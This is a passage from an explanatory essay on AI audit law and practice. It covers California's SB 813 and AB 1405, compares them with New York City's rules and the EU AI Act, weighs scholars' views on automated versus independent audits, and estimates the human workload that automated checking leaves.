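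SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for "independent verification organizations", which will be auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. The companies they assess may pay them at market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result. An earlier version of the bill would have created a commission to write minimum and advanced standards for AI systems, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final version does not create this commission.

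Audits are voluntary under SB 813, but the law gives companies an incentive to have one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit to a standard identified under the law will be relevant evidence, though not conclusive.

The second law, AB 1405, covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts such an audit in California must be registered. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not check their own work. The audit team also may not include anyone who, in the past year, had an important role at the company in the subject of the audit.

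An earlier draft of the law would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars them only while they are working on the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for the company could apply soon afterward, and might therefore write a gentler report.

AB 1405 also requires auditors to describe the limits of their work, including any important gaps in the evidence or access they had. A report like the one on OpenAI's agents would have to disclose that its authors could not query the main model. California's reports should be fuller than New York's public summaries, which often omit basic facts, but the auditor gives the report to the company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it.

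The table compares the three legal systems using the six steps from a result to assurance.

| Step | New York City | EU AI Act | California's two laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | None, only a prescribed calculation | The system meets the Act's requirements | The company's controls meet a state law |
| Metric | Impact ratio | Left to standards and providers | Left to recognised industry standards |
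| Threshold | None | No figure for data quality | None |
| Deployed version | Audit under a year old, possibly on other employers' data | New assessment after a substantial change, and monitoring after sale | Auditor must report gaps in evidence and access |
| Independent reader | Required | Not required for most listed uses | Required for audits under AB 1405 |
| Duty to act on failure | None in this law | Provider must correct the system | None in these laws |

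None of the three supplies all six steps. More laws may follow. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit", and two members of Congress introduced a federal bill in July.

### What audits are for

Lupo and colleagues make the best case for automation. A yearly audit will miss an AI agent that a company starts in the morning and shuts down by lunchtime. Even for a system that runs all year, such as the lender's, a yearly average can hide a gap that a monthly check would catch. If systems outnumber auditors by thousands to one, many systems will go unchecked unless the checks are automated.

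Ragnedda and Ruiu object that checks of this kind can certify a system with the wrong aim. They describe "bias laundering", in which a political choice about what to predict becomes a technical target. The system then passes its tests, and the choice is presented to the public as if an audit had approved it, which can happen without anyone intending it. Their main example is the health algorithm that predicted cost instead of need. More frequent checks of its cost predictions would only have repeated the mistake. They add that a statistically balanced system can still enforce a punitive welfare policy.

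The proposal is for auditors to record who chose the system's goal and to ask, in every important audit, who controls the system, who gains from it and who can challenge its decisions. For example, a public body's contract should guarantee access to change logs and incident reports, and allow the body to switch supplier without losing essential data. An agency that saves money by automating benefit claims should count the hours that claimants spend correcting its errors. The proposal is supported by an argument and a strong example, but it would take a trial to show whether asking these questions changes what institutions do.

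Diakopoulos starts with the people who use an audit. A regulator, court or citizens' group still has to understand the information an audit produces and act on it. An audit's usefulness depends on the auditor's independence, access and methods. Independence and access arguably matter more than methods, because a company that chooses its auditor, or the data the auditor sees, can defeat even an excellent method. But Diakopoulos argues that methods still matter, because a rigorous audit leaves a company less room to dispute the findings.

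New York's law required independent auditors, and the ratio they calculated was simple enough for a spreadsheet. But the public learned little from the audits, because applicants' details were missing, employers decided for themselves whether the law covered them, and a bad ratio had no automatic consequence. Calculating the ratio every night would not have solved any of these problems.

The three positions conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different steps. Lupo and colleagues focus mainly on gathering evidence, Diakopoulos on who reads it and what they can see, and Ragnedda and Ruiu on the original claim and the right to challenge it. A monitoring system could serve all three purposes if outsiders could inspect it and the people affected had helped choose its goals.

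One remaining disagreement is whether an audit should be able to conclude that a system ought not to exist. In the posture framework, the chain of evidence begins with regulation, so a system with a harmful but legal aim can pass every test. Ragnedda and Ruiu want the audit itself to question the aim. Diakopoulos allows auditors to take their standards from ethics as well as law, but also quotes a warning that some of AI's effects on society are "not amenable to audits". On that view, a legislature or public inquiry may be better placed to decide whether to automate welfare decisions at all.

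The other disagreement is about whose evidence to trust. Continuous monitoring mostly uses a company's own logs and controls, since only the company can collect evidence continuously. An outsider who distrusts the company will also distrust a passing result on its dashboard. Letting the outsider choose some of the tests and compare the logs with the product's public behaviour would help, but the company would have to give up some control.

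### The work left for people

When an audit is automated, people read fewer records and spend more time on decisions that used to be implicit in the reading. A reviewer reading job applications can notice that something seems unfair without defining unfairness, but before software can check for it, people have to choose the metric, the groups and the threshold.

People also have to keep checking the software's results. If reviewers label 1,000 chatbot replies each quarter, at two minutes a reply, they will spend about 133 hours a year. The sample should include replies that the software passed, because reviewers who see only flagged replies will find its false alarms but not the faults it missed.

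Software can easily track more measures, but staff then have more alarms to investigate. A company that checks 500 measures each month, with a 1% false-alarm rate, will investigate about 60 false alarms a year. At two days each, these would occupy one employee for more than half the working year, not counting time spent on real faults.

Complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. An applicant with a stammer may know that a video interview tool cut her off, although New York's bias audit has no category for disability. Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to verify that people in her position can reach a human with the authority to correct the decision before it is too late.

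Complaints depend on people knowing that software was involved. New York City requires employers to notify applicants who live there at least ten business days before using an automated hiring tool to assess them. Someone who suspects a violation can complain to the city, but its guidance asks for the tool's name and type, which an applicant who never received the notice is unlikely to know.
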